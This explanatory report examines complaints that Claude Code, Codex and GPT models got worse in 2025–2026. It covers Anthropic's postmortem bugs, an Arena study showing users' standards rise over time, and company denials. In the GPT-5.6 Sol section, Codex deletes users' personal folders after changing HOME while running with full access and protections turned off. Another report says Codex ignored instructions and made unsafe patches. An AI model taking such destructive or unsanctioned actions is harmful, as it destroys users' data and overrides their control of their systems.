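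Anthropic's staff rejected the wider accusation that the company had secretly weakened Claude. Cherny answered one such post with "This is false." On 11 April his colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic doesn't degrade its models to cope with demand. He added that changes to how Claude's thinking was displayed had affected some users' measurements, and that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. The day before, Anthropic had fixed a bug that was making Claude lose its own reasoning.

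### The three changes

Anthropic described that bug on 23 April in its postmortem, together with two deliberate changes that had gone badly.

| Change | Period | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorten long waits |
| Earlier thinking deleted on every turn, by mistake | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume |
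| Limit on the length of messages | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Make Opus 4.7 less wordy |

Anthropic found all three in the harness or its settings, unlike the bugs of 2025.

The company's tests had shown that lower effort made Claude slightly less intelligent on most tasks but greatly shortened waits, and it misjudged which mattered more to users. It then added several reminders that people could raise the effort setting, but most stayed on medium.

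Some subscribers may have waited longer than others for the old default to return. The postmortem dates the reversal to 7 April, but the changelog entry for that day, as VentureBeat describes it, covers business plans, people paying through the API and customers of other companies' clouds, and doesn't mention individual subscribers. By 23 April, the default was high or above for everyone.

### One bug, two complaints

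The bug of 26 March explains why some people found Claude forgetful and why others were reaching their usage limits much sooner than before. The two complaints had seemed unrelated.

Claude Code sends the whole conversation to Anthropic's servers on every turn. This normally includes Claude's earlier thinking, so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits. To avoid processing the same text again, the servers store the results for a while, which is called *prompt caching*. A new request can reuse the stored results only up to the point where its text first differs from the earlier request's.

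After an hour without activity, the stored results have expired, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to delete old thinking at that point because this would shorten the request without losing any usable stored results. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, but after a single idle hour it deleted all but the latest block of thinking on every turn for the rest of the session.

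Suppose Claude works out that it must keep an odd-looking function because a test depends on it. A turn or two later, the function is still there, but Claude no longer has its reasoning for keeping it. Claude might then delete the function or investigate it again. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

Each deletion also meant that the new request no longer matched the stored one, so the servers had to process text again that they had handled moments earlier. Anthropic believes that this is why people's limits ran out faster. At the prices in benvanik's text, it costs 12.5 times as much to store a token as to reuse one. Take a conversation of 100,000 tokens, to which the user adds another 1,000:

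$$\frac{101{,}000 \times 12.5}{100{,}000 \times 1 + 1{,}000 \times 12.5} \approx 11$$

If the servers couldn't reuse anything, this turn would cost about 11 times as much as usual. Anthropic hasn't published how much of each conversation the servers had to reprocess, so the real increase may have been smaller. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but Shihipar had explained in February that caching lowers Anthropic's costs and lets it offer more generous limits (quoted in Willison, 2026).

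### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and a typical automated test runs a new session without a break. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public build, a separate change in how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with queued messages also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

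Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

If the display change suppressed the bug for most customers too, the bug can explain only a minority of the complaints. That would also help explain why the bug lasted 15 days even though Shihipar had written in February that his team runs alerts on how often requests reuse stored results. The display change may even have been the one Laurenzo blamed, in which case many people avoided the bug because their display hid the thinking.

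The length limit was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It had passed several weeks of tests. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

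A 3% drop is easy to miss. If Claude normally solves 60% of the tasks, and "3%" means three percentage points, testers need about 4,200 attempts with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A drop that size can also appear by chance if testers run enough evaluations. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or publish the number of attempts.

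According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that the limit was still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. But the words the user quotes, "short and concise", don't appear in the instruction Anthropic published. The user may have found a different instruction that also asks for brevity.

### Which outside claims were right

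Before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned the theory that users were simply getting used to Claude and noticing more of its flaws. That may have been true of some users, but others had identified a real fault.

| Claim | Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The lower default effort made Claude worse | Right | Right |
| Claude became careless when Anthropic hid its thinking (Laurenzo) | Probably right | Not supported |
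| Bugs were deleting context and wasting the cache (ice-ice-bear) | Right | Close |
| A shorter cache lifetime used up people's limits (seanGSISG) | Right | Real change, disputed effect |
| Opus 4.6 had lost 15 points of accuracy (BridgeMind) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic weakened Claude to save computing power | Right about a decline | Unproven |

InfoQ says the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes in the postmortem, but the dates don't fit. Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the caching bug and none of the length limit. Lower effort could explain the later and smaller fall, from about 3 reads per edit in late February to about 2 in late March.

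Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, and Cherny found some evidence that it may have been at fault. A few hours after his reply to Laurenzo, he wrote that he had read five transcripts from another user, whose effort setting had been high throughout. Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment company's software, and had answered correctly on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking as a temporary fix. The user did so and reported that the results were still poor.

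Lower default effort can't explain that user's experience or that of Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as finding Claude "extremely sloppy" with effort set to the maximum. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so Anthropic has left open whether the feature was part of the problem.

Other users looked for faults in Claude Code itself, which they could examine because it runs on their own computers. On 3 April, a week before Anthropic fixed the caching bug, *Claude Code Cache Bug Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) listed several faults that could produce the same two symptoms. One silently removed the results of earlier tool calls in the middle of a session. Another made Claude Code resend an entire conversation without using the cache when someone resumed it. The fault in the postmortem was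 also in Claude Code, but it was a different one that removed thinking.

The GitHub user seanGSISG analysed nearly 120,000 requests and concluded that Anthropic had cut the lifetime of stored results from an hour to five minutes in early March. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed a change on 6 March but denied that it was a step backwards. He explained that storing results for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if later requests reuse them often enough. Whether the change made people reach their limits faster therefore depends on how they work.

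*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) includes two more figures. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nobody can assess this figure without knowing how he combined the three. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These results are nearly identical, and comparing different models doesn't show that any of them got worse that spring.

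The suspicion that Anthropic was saving computing power had some basis. On 26 March, the day it shipped the caching bug, Anthropic also tightened session limits at busy times. Shihipar attributed this to growing demand and expected about 7% of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Lower effort and shorter conversations also save computing power, but they make Claude faster and help subscribers stay within their limits, which were the reasons Anthropic gave. The company's motive therefore can't be inferred from these changes alone.

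## 2026: complaints about OpenAI's new models, and evidence that users' standards rise

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the day Anthropic published its postmortem on Claude Code. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that users were complaining about the new model's quality within a month. In July, users also complained about GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, people argued mostly about its price. Few of the complaints included measurements, so it is often hard to tell whether the product or its users had changed.

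### GPT-5.5: one confirmed fault and many impressions

On 15 May, OpenAI opened an incident on its status page about "reports of GPT 5.5 performing worse for some users". According to the copy in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), the company applied a fix about eight hours later and closed the incident on 17 May. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance in Codex. The users had been right about a decline, but he didn't say what the issues were or how much harm they had done.

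Complaints continued after the fix. aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* describes a burst of them on Reddit on 21 and 22 May, including a thread called "Nerfed Nerfed Nerfed". In the same week, some ChatGPT Pro subscribers found that the "Heavy" thinking option had disappeared. Some accounts offered two reasoning levels, while others still had four. A person who lost the top level could have got worse answers from an unchanged model, but nobody quoted in the article had compared answers from before and after.

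Several other reports from these weeks contain only anecdotal evidence. A business customer wrote on 1 June, in a post preserved in *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks* (2026), that GPT-5.5 had become faster, used more context and produced work that the company mostly threw away. The person who started the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* admitted that the impression was subjective. Another participant said it felt like using GPT-5.3, and someone replied asking people to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send in the session ID.

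In early June, one user reported the opposite experience. *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* (2026) says that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become hard to control and that switching to GPT-5.5 had brought things back to normal. The user claimed to have kept the same workflow, but also described a new, very strict routine of making backups, allowing one change at a time and approving each patch. That routine could account for much of the improvement.

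The best evidence against GPT-5.5 came from the developer vguptaa45, who reported in late June that the model's reasoning often stopped at exactly 516 tokens. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) says he audited 390,195 records stored on his own computer. Reasoning lengths normally vary widely, so a cluster at a single number suggests a cause in the software, such as a limit. Users' rising standards couldn't produce this pattern. But the cluster alone doesn't show that the answers got worse, because some questions need no more than 516 tokens of reasoning. Showing harm would require running the same tasks many times and checking whether the runs that stopped at 516 failed more often than the others.

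### GPT-5.6 Sol: a smaller window and deleted files

Willison (2026) quotes a 12 July post in which Sottiaux announced changes that would make GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board". The next day, a user noticed that Codex had reduced the model's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Codex keeps 5% of the window in reserve, which leaves 258,400 tokens. Vaughan (2026) points out that this is about a quarter of the 1,050,000 tokens the model can handle.

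OpenAI gave no reason for the cut. Vaughan attributes it to cost, since 272,000 tokens is also the length above which OpenAI charges developers more. Sottiaux's announcement hadn't mentioned the window or a limit on context, so it isn't clear whether the cut was one of his efficiency changes. It was close to a silent change, because most users had no notice of it, although programmers could find the new figure in the model catalogue that Codex downloads.

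The reduction is well documented, but its effect on people's work is not. With a smaller window, Codex has to compact (summarise) long conversations more often. If it does so whenever the window is full, and each summary takes up 20,000 tokens, the room for new text between summaries falls from 333,400 tokens to 238,400, so Codex compacts about 40% more often. One user complained that Codex now lost track of the original task. The new limit is almost exactly the lowest at which Salle and colleagues had found no drop in performance in their small test of an older Codex model.

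OpenAI confirmed a more alarming complaint on 16 July. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux wrote that his team had investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off its protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `HOME`, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The reports don't show that GPT-5.6 was worse than earlier models, because nobody had counted how often those models did the same thing.

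OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* describes "significant optimizations at every major layer", including the serving layer and the harness that Codex shares with ChatGPT Work. Any of these changes could have affected quality, but the company presented them as savings, and no outside test links them to a decline.

On 6 August, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without changing its name. This time it published a notice, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which promised more reliable facts and more focused answers. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own test, 68% fewer of the new Sol's answers contained a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The figure doesn't show whether the new Sol was better than the old one.

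The Decoder adds that the update didn't apply to Codex or ChatGPT Work. This weakens a claim in the forum post *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, whose author thought ordinary chats were getting worse reasoning than Work on the same account and took this as a strong sign of a fault. After 6 August, the two products used differently tuned versions of Sol, so some difference was to be expected. The post also repeats reports, which its author couldn't verify, that OpenAI was secretly sending Sol users to a smaller model. Without the request data that other users said they had seen, this suspicion is only anecdotal.

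### GPT-6 Astra: complaints about access and price

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, many paying customers couldn't use it at first. Business customers in a cybersecurity programme got it before ordinary subscribers, and Sam Altman apologised for the rollout, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

By 6 September, people on Hacker News were complaining about the cost. The AI Downside's *'Expensive AF'* (2026) quotes a user who put in $10 and hit a spending limit mid-task after using $3.50. Astra's tokens cost about 2.5 times as much as its predecessor's. Another user argued that a more expensive model is worth using for code review only if it finds bugs that the cheaper one misses, and complained that nobody tests this. The AI Downside exists to document the faults of AI products, so it would have had every reason to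 report any complaints that Astra was getting worse. But a few days is too short a time to notice a gradual decline.

### Two fixed answers and a rising bar

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues tested whether people's standards rise even when a model stays the same. (The lead author is Zihan Chen, not the Lingjiao Chen who compared GPT-4's snapshots in 2023.)

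They used votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Besides picking one of the two anonymous answers, a visitor can vote for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues describe the last option with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a bar $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

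Suppose two answers have a quality of 6 and 4. If the voter's bar is at 5, they pick the better answer. If the bar rises to 7, they reject both, even though neither answer has changed. A voter whose bar stays at 5 may also reject both after reading more carefully, because noticing more flaws could lower their rating of the better answer to 4.5. Chen and colleagues call people pickier in both cases, since the votes don't show which one happened.

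Higher standards should therefore lead people to reject more answers. They needn't change which model people prefer, because people can choose between two answers without applying an outside standard. The stronger model's share of wins can therefore help test two other explanations. It would have moved towards 50% if voters had stopped paying attention, and it would have fallen if the model had got worse.

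### What happened to the votes

The researchers had 1,795,852 blind votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. They kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed, either as dated snapshots or as open models with published weights. These votes covered 2,231 pairs of models. To avoid confusing weak pairs with harsh voters, they compared each pair only with itself at other times, using the equation

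$$\text{chance of "both are bad"} = \alpha_p + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

where $\alpha_p$ is a separate starting level for each pair and $\beta$ is the monthly change that the pairs have in common.

On average, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time, and $\beta$ was 1.71 percentage points a month. The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed about the same.

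Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so this simple comparison gives a rise of about 1.5 percentage points a month, close to the main estimate. The pairs share some models and voters, so their results aren't independent.

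A rise of 1.71 points a month would total about 26 points over 15 months, but the month-by-month estimates put August 2024 only 17.8 points above May 2023. The monthly rate is probably higher because 92% of the votes date from 2024, when rejections were rising faster. Even the 17.8 points include a sudden jump in the last week of the data, when traffic also surged. Leaving that week out lowers the monthly rate to 1.56 points.

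The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner. Its share showed no trend in 2024, and the margin of error allows for a change of at most about two points either way over the period. Rejections rose by about 14 points in the same months. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell at first, by as much as 9.4 points. Few people were voting then, and on a small set of early models, so the finding of a stable ranking applies to 2024.

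Across the whole site, people didn't reject both answers less often as models improved. They did so 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the earlier month. The researchers compare this to a treadmill.

### Prompts, servers and the web page

The rise could have had causes other than voters' standards. People could have asked harder questions, companies could have changed how they served a fixed model, or a redesign of the page could have led more people to click "both are bad". Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis in 28 ways. The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in all but one.

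| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for measured features of the prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts, one question only | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Pairs of open models | 2.12 |
| Pairs of models with steady answer lengths | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
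| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |

The prompts remain the biggest problem, because the data don't include their text. The researchers knew each prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or maths, and whether a language model had given it any of seven labels, such as "complexity". Two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. Someone who asked for a sorting program in 2023 might have asked for a whole game in 2024, and both could count as complex coding questions.

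Chen and colleagues calculated that unmeasured features of the prompts would need 36 times the influence of the measured ones to explain the whole rise. This assumes that even a perfect description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If a perfect description could explain 10%, the multiple would fall to 2.7. The rise on easy prompts is better evidence, because those prompts have less room to get harder.

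Something besides the voters also seems to have changed. Meta's Llama 3 70B has published weights, but its answers got nearly 6% longer each month, even after the researchers adjusted for the opponent and for the prompt's language and length. Either people were asking it for different things or someone had changed how it was served. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked had steady answer lengths. Among pairs of those eight, rejections rose more slowly, by 1.16 percentage points a month, but voters also rejected these pairs less often on average, 11.9% of the time. In both groups the monthly rise was about a tenth of the average rejection rate, so changes in serving probably don't account for most of the increase.

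The checks on the web page rely on the public history of its code, which records 56 changes, 11 of them major. Rejections kept rising between changes, and the jumps at major changes were no bigger on average than those on dates chosen for comparison. However, the history gives the dates when programmers edited the code, and the edits may have gone live later.

### The same voters, and new ones

Ratings of a product often fall over time because its first users are enthusiasts and later ones are harder to please. To rule this out, the researchers followed 24,508 voters who had used the site for at least a month. Their rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter test, limited to cases where the same voter had judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. That test had 11,642 votes, so the true figure could be from about 1.0 to 3.6.

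New voters were also harsher than earlier newcomers. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. They hadn't learned to be strict by voting on Arena, so they may have brought higher standards from using other chatbots.

Surprisingly, seeing a very good model didn't make people harsher in their next vote. If standards do rise with experience, they must rise gradually.

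Each "voter" in these data is a network address. People in an office can share one address, and one person can use several, at home, at work and on a phone. If different people in an office voted in January and June, the researchers would have treated them as one person whose standards had changed. This weakens the comparison of the same voter over time, but it affects the results for newcomers less.

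### Using fixed models to measure the drift

If every fixed model appears to decline at the same rate, researchers can use the other models to estimate how much of one model's apparent decline to ignore. Chen and colleagues call this *re-anchoring*. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change in rejections from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it from the change in the model's own pairs. If rejections rose by 8 points for one model and by 7 for the others, the adjusted rise would be 1 point.

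Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone who tracked these ratings one model at a time would have concluded that nearly all the models were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise.

This is strong evidence that the models shared a common change, not separate faults in each. It is weaker evidence that voters had become pickier, because harder questions would also affect every model at once, and the correction would remove that effect too. The difference between these two explanations doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model has declined.

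The researchers can't say why standards rose, either. They didn't know which chatbots the voters used elsewhere. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over time, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew during those months, including how ambitious people's requests were.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the complaints of 2026. The data end in August 2024, before Codex or Claude Code existed in their current form. People who visit a site to compare chatbots aren't typical users, and most of them asked a single question and judged the answer without knowing which model had written it. A programmer who spends weeks on one project with a named model can notice a lost instruction or a broken file that an Arena voter would never see, but can also be influenced by the model's reputation.

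### Why a sudden decline needs another explanation

Users' standards rise too slowly to explain why a model seems to get worse overnight. At Arena's average rate, rising standards would have added about 0.11 percentage points to the share of rejections during the 48 hours of trouble with GPT-5.5 in May. That is one extra rejection in roughly 900 votes, too small a change for anyone to notice.

They also affect competing products together. If people reject one product's answers more often but judge its rivals as before, a general rise in standards can't be the reason. The size of the decline left to explain is

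$$(\text{product after} - \text{product before}) - (\text{rivals after} - \text{rivals before})$$

Suppose the share of rejected answers rises in a week from 17% to 27% for one coding agent, and from 17% to 17.4% for fixed models on the same tasks. Rising standards could account for 0.4 points of the agent's increase, leaving 9.6 unexplained. The confirmed faults in Claude Code fit this pattern, since they began on particular dates and affected particular products. Users' standards don't fall overnight, so if answers improve as soon as a company reverses a change, rising standards can't have been the problem.

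The comparison with rivals is necessary because users' verdicts can also change abruptly while the models stay the same. When GPT-4o arrived on Arena in May 2024, rejections of unchanged models jumped by about five points. A company looking only at its own ratings that week might have searched for a nonexistent bug in its model.

Even a sudden rise in complaints about one product doesn't prove that it has a fault. A viral post can lead thousands of people to look for flaws in one model, and a price rise or a tighter usage limit can make them less forgiving. The complaints about Codex on 21 and 22 May came less than a week after OpenAI admitted a real problem. Another fault may have caused them, or people may have been watching more closely.

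Rising standards explain the slower complaints better, but some of these complaints are too severe for that explanation. The business customer who posted on 1 June had used GPT-5.5 since its release less than six weeks earlier. At Arena's rate, rising standards would add about two rejections per hundred votes in that time. That is too few to explain why the company mostly discarded the work of a model that "initially looked very promising". If the post is accurate, there must have been another cause, such as a fault in Codex, a different setting or harder work.

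## What companies denied from 2023 to 2026, and what came out later

The company that runs a model can check its own records for the cause of a complaint, and OpenAI and Anthropic have often answered complaints with a public denial. Each denial ruled out something specific, such as new weights, a changed API, lower quality at busy times or an intention to make the model worse. Many were only a sentence or two on social media. Simon Willison copied several onto his blog, from a remark about OpenAI's API in Willison (2023) to one about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Willison (2024).

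| Speaker and date | Wording | What it denied | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI, early June 2023 | "The API does not just change without us telling you." | Unannounced changes to the API | OpenAI gave notice before it moved the API's aliases that month |
| Peter Welinder, OpenAI, 13 July 2023 | "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." | A decline in ability | Chen, Zaharia and Zou found worse results on some tasks and better ones on others; OpenAI accepted that some tasks might have got worse |
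| OpenAI's ChatGPT account, 8 December 2023 | "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional" | Recent new weights, and intent | OpenAI released a model meant to be less lazy in January, but never gave a cause |
| Jason Clinton, Anthropic, April 2024 | "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded" | Changed weights, software or temperature | Nothing about that period; in 2025 Anthropic found faults that arose while the weights stayed the same |
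| Alex Albert, Anthropic, 26 August 2024 | "we've made no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline" | Changed weights or serving layer | Nothing either way |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, November 2024 | "never changed the weights of the model without telling anyone" | Unannounced new weights | Amodei himself mentioned brief tests of new models on some users |
| Anthropic, 17 September 2025 | "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." | Lower quality under load | Anthropic admitted three bugs in the same postmortem, one of which a load-balancing change had made worse |
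| Anthropic, 23 April 2026 | "We never intentionally degrade our models" | Intent | Anthropic disclosed in the same postmortem that it had knowingly traded some intelligence for speed |
| A commenter who claimed to work at OpenAI, May 2026 | "we don't switch to heavily quantized models" | Lower quality under load | Nothing either way |

### The API, the average and the date

Kilpatrick's remark was about the API. Willison pointed out that it didn't cover ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated much more often. That was a large omission because many of the people complaining used ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* reports that complaints often mentioned a difference between the API and ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly adjusted the model.

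OpenAI seems to have kept his promise about the API. It announced new model versions on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), two weeks before it moved names such as `gpt-4` to them. It had planned to withdraw the March snapshots of GPT-4 in September, but after feedback it extended support until at least June 2024.

Some developers doubted that even the dated snapshots stayed fixed. In *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer claimed that OpenAI had continued to train them. Someone replied insisting that "they really are static" and asked for evidence. Another person said that the snapshots were intended to be static, and that "if something changed, it's a bug." This described only OpenAI's intent, so a developer whose program had stopped working would still need to know whether there was a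 bug.

Welinder's denial was about GPT-4's overall ability. A model can improve overall and still get worse at particular tasks. Suppose a new version gains 5 points on seven tasks and loses 10 points on three. Its average change is

$$\frac{7 \times 5 - 3 \times 10}{10} = +0.5 \text{ points}$$

The company can truthfully call this version smarter, but someone who uses it only for one of the three tasks sees a 10-point fall. A week after Welinder's post, OpenAI conceded that although most metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

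Welinder had also asked users for examples. In one, which he called a bug, GPT-4 gave the right answer only on its second attempt. His hypothesis about the complaints in general was that "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before." The study of Arena votes later gave this idea some support, since people rejected unchanged models' answers more and more often.

The denial that OpenAI (2023) posted in December 2023 covered less than four weeks. GPT-4 Turbo had come out just before that period, so a model that had been lazy since its release would be consistent with both the complaints and the denial.

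Others made OpenAI's denial sound broader than it was. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, reported that OpenAI had made no changes since 11 November. The denial covered only the model, so OpenAI could have edited ChatGPT's system prompt in those weeks without contradicting itself. Nagpaul attributed the denial to Sam Altman, although it came from the ChatGPT account.

### A frozen file

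Clinton gave the most technical denial, in reply to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. According to Willison's copy of the reply, he wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file and run "exactly the same software". He added that he and his colleagues saw nowhere that drift could happen.

In September 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had made Claude's responses worse. The company was serving Claude on three makes of chip, each with its own optimisations, and all three bugs arose in the software around the weights. The bugs show that unchanged weights aren't enough to rule out a decline, though they don't show that Claude 3 had got worse in April 2024.

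Albert's denial, four months after Clinton's, also covered the inference pipeline, which is part of the serving layer. He wrote that an initial investigation had found no "widespread issues". But Anthropic wrote in both of its later postmortems that it had at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A bug that started as small as the routing bug could well have escaped notice in August 2024 too.

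Anthropic did find one fault a few months after Albert's statement, the dropped-token problem of December 2024. The company hasn't said when the fault began or whether it affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it had been there since that model's release, Albert would still have been right that nothing had changed.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was unusually open about the exceptions to his own denial. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that Anthropic sometimes ran A/B tests, giving some users a new model shortly before its release. A day or two before Anthropic announced the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few people remarked that the model had suddenly got much better. They were right, because they had been using the successor. Anthropic had given them different weights without an announcement, so "never" is true only if such a test doesn't count as changing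 the model.

The other exception was the system prompt, which Amodei thought was unlikely to make a model dumber. Anthropic's experience in April 2026 is evidence against this view, because the system prompt's instruction to be brief helped make Claude Code worse at programming.

### Denials about motive

In September 2025, Anthropic denied lowering Claude's quality for certain reasons, but it didn't deny that quality had fallen. Its load-balancing change of 29 August had made Claude worse by sending many more requests to the wrong servers, though Anthropic hadn't lowered quality because the servers were busy. A user who noticed that Claude did worse at some hours than at others could therefore have been right, but wrong to think that Anthropic had a policy of lowering quality at those hours.

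Anthropic also said that the problems users had reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone", which is harder to defend. Anthropic could only know this by matching the complaints to the bugs, but its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations. It also failed to reproduce one of the bugs on Sonnet 4. Some users may have been complaining about other things, including faults Claude had always had.

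Anthropic's April 2026 denial best shows how a denial can be literally true and still mislead. The company wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. It also wrote that it had tested medium effort in Claude Code, found "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency", and made medium the default.

Anthropic can defend the denial in several ways. The weights were the same either way, and anyone could switch back to the high setting. The company says it explained its reasons in a message inside Claude Code. It also believed the change was an improvement overall, because long waits had made the program look frozen.

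But most people kept the default, so they got a product that Anthropic knew was slightly less intelligent. Anthropic had decided that the speed was worth it. Whether Anthropic intentionally degraded its model depends on whether foreseeing and accepting a drawback counts as intending it, and on whether "model" means the weights or the product people use. A customer who had just lost a day's work would probably have understood "we never intentionally degrade our models" as a promise about the product.

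Readers of the full postmortem could see the trade-off, but earlier in April they had only short replies. Techzine reported at the time that Boris Cherny described the recent changes as product choices, including new defaults for how much computation Claude used, and that Anthropic emphasised it hadn't altered the model's foundation in a way that reduced quality. That seems to have been true, but all three faults Anthropic later confirmed were outside the model.

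A sincere denial can also become outdated within days. On 11 April, Thariq Shihipar denied that Anthropic weakened its models to cope with demand. The company was probably already testing the instruction to be brief, which it released five days later.

In the argument over Arena's ratings in May 2026, the OpenAI employee guaranteed that OpenAI didn't "nerf" its models when demand was high, and specifically that it didn't switch to heavily quantised ones. Someone asked whether "heavily" left room for light quantisation. Someone else was willing to bet that OpenAI quantised its models from the start. That would be compatible with the denial, since a model that was always quantised doesn't get worse after its release.

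The same commenter acknowledged that OpenAI often changed ChatGPT and Codex to try to improve them. Two months later, the company cut Codex's context window by 100,000 tokens. The guarantee about busy periods didn't cover this cut, which applied at all hours.

### Switches that Google and OpenAI confirmed

In two cases from 2025, users noticed they were getting a different model from the one they had chosen, and the company confirmed it.

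The first involved a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro whose name ended in "03-25", for 25 March. In May Google redirected that name to a newer version, "05-06". It mentioned the redirect when it announced the new version but gave no advance warning. Google did state in its documentation that previews could change. Developers objected that a date in a model's name normally means the model is fixed, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic.

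A participant in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a thread on Google's developer forum, said that people using Google's Vertex API still got the March model. If so, two developers could have sent the same prompt to the same dated model name through different Google services and received answers from different models. Each would have had good reason to think the other was mistaken.

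The new version was also worse at some things. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes some of the criticism of its performance outside coding as valid. In June Google released another version, and Kilpatrick, who had moved there from OpenAI, said that it closed the gap on "03-25 regressions". In this case the complaints of decline were right, and the decline occurred because Google had replaced the model but kept its name.

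Google later redirected "05-06" as well. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that its answers had become less detailed and less accurate, and now resembled those of the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going only by the answers, the customer asked whether Google had silently redirected the name, and a reply confirmed that it had.

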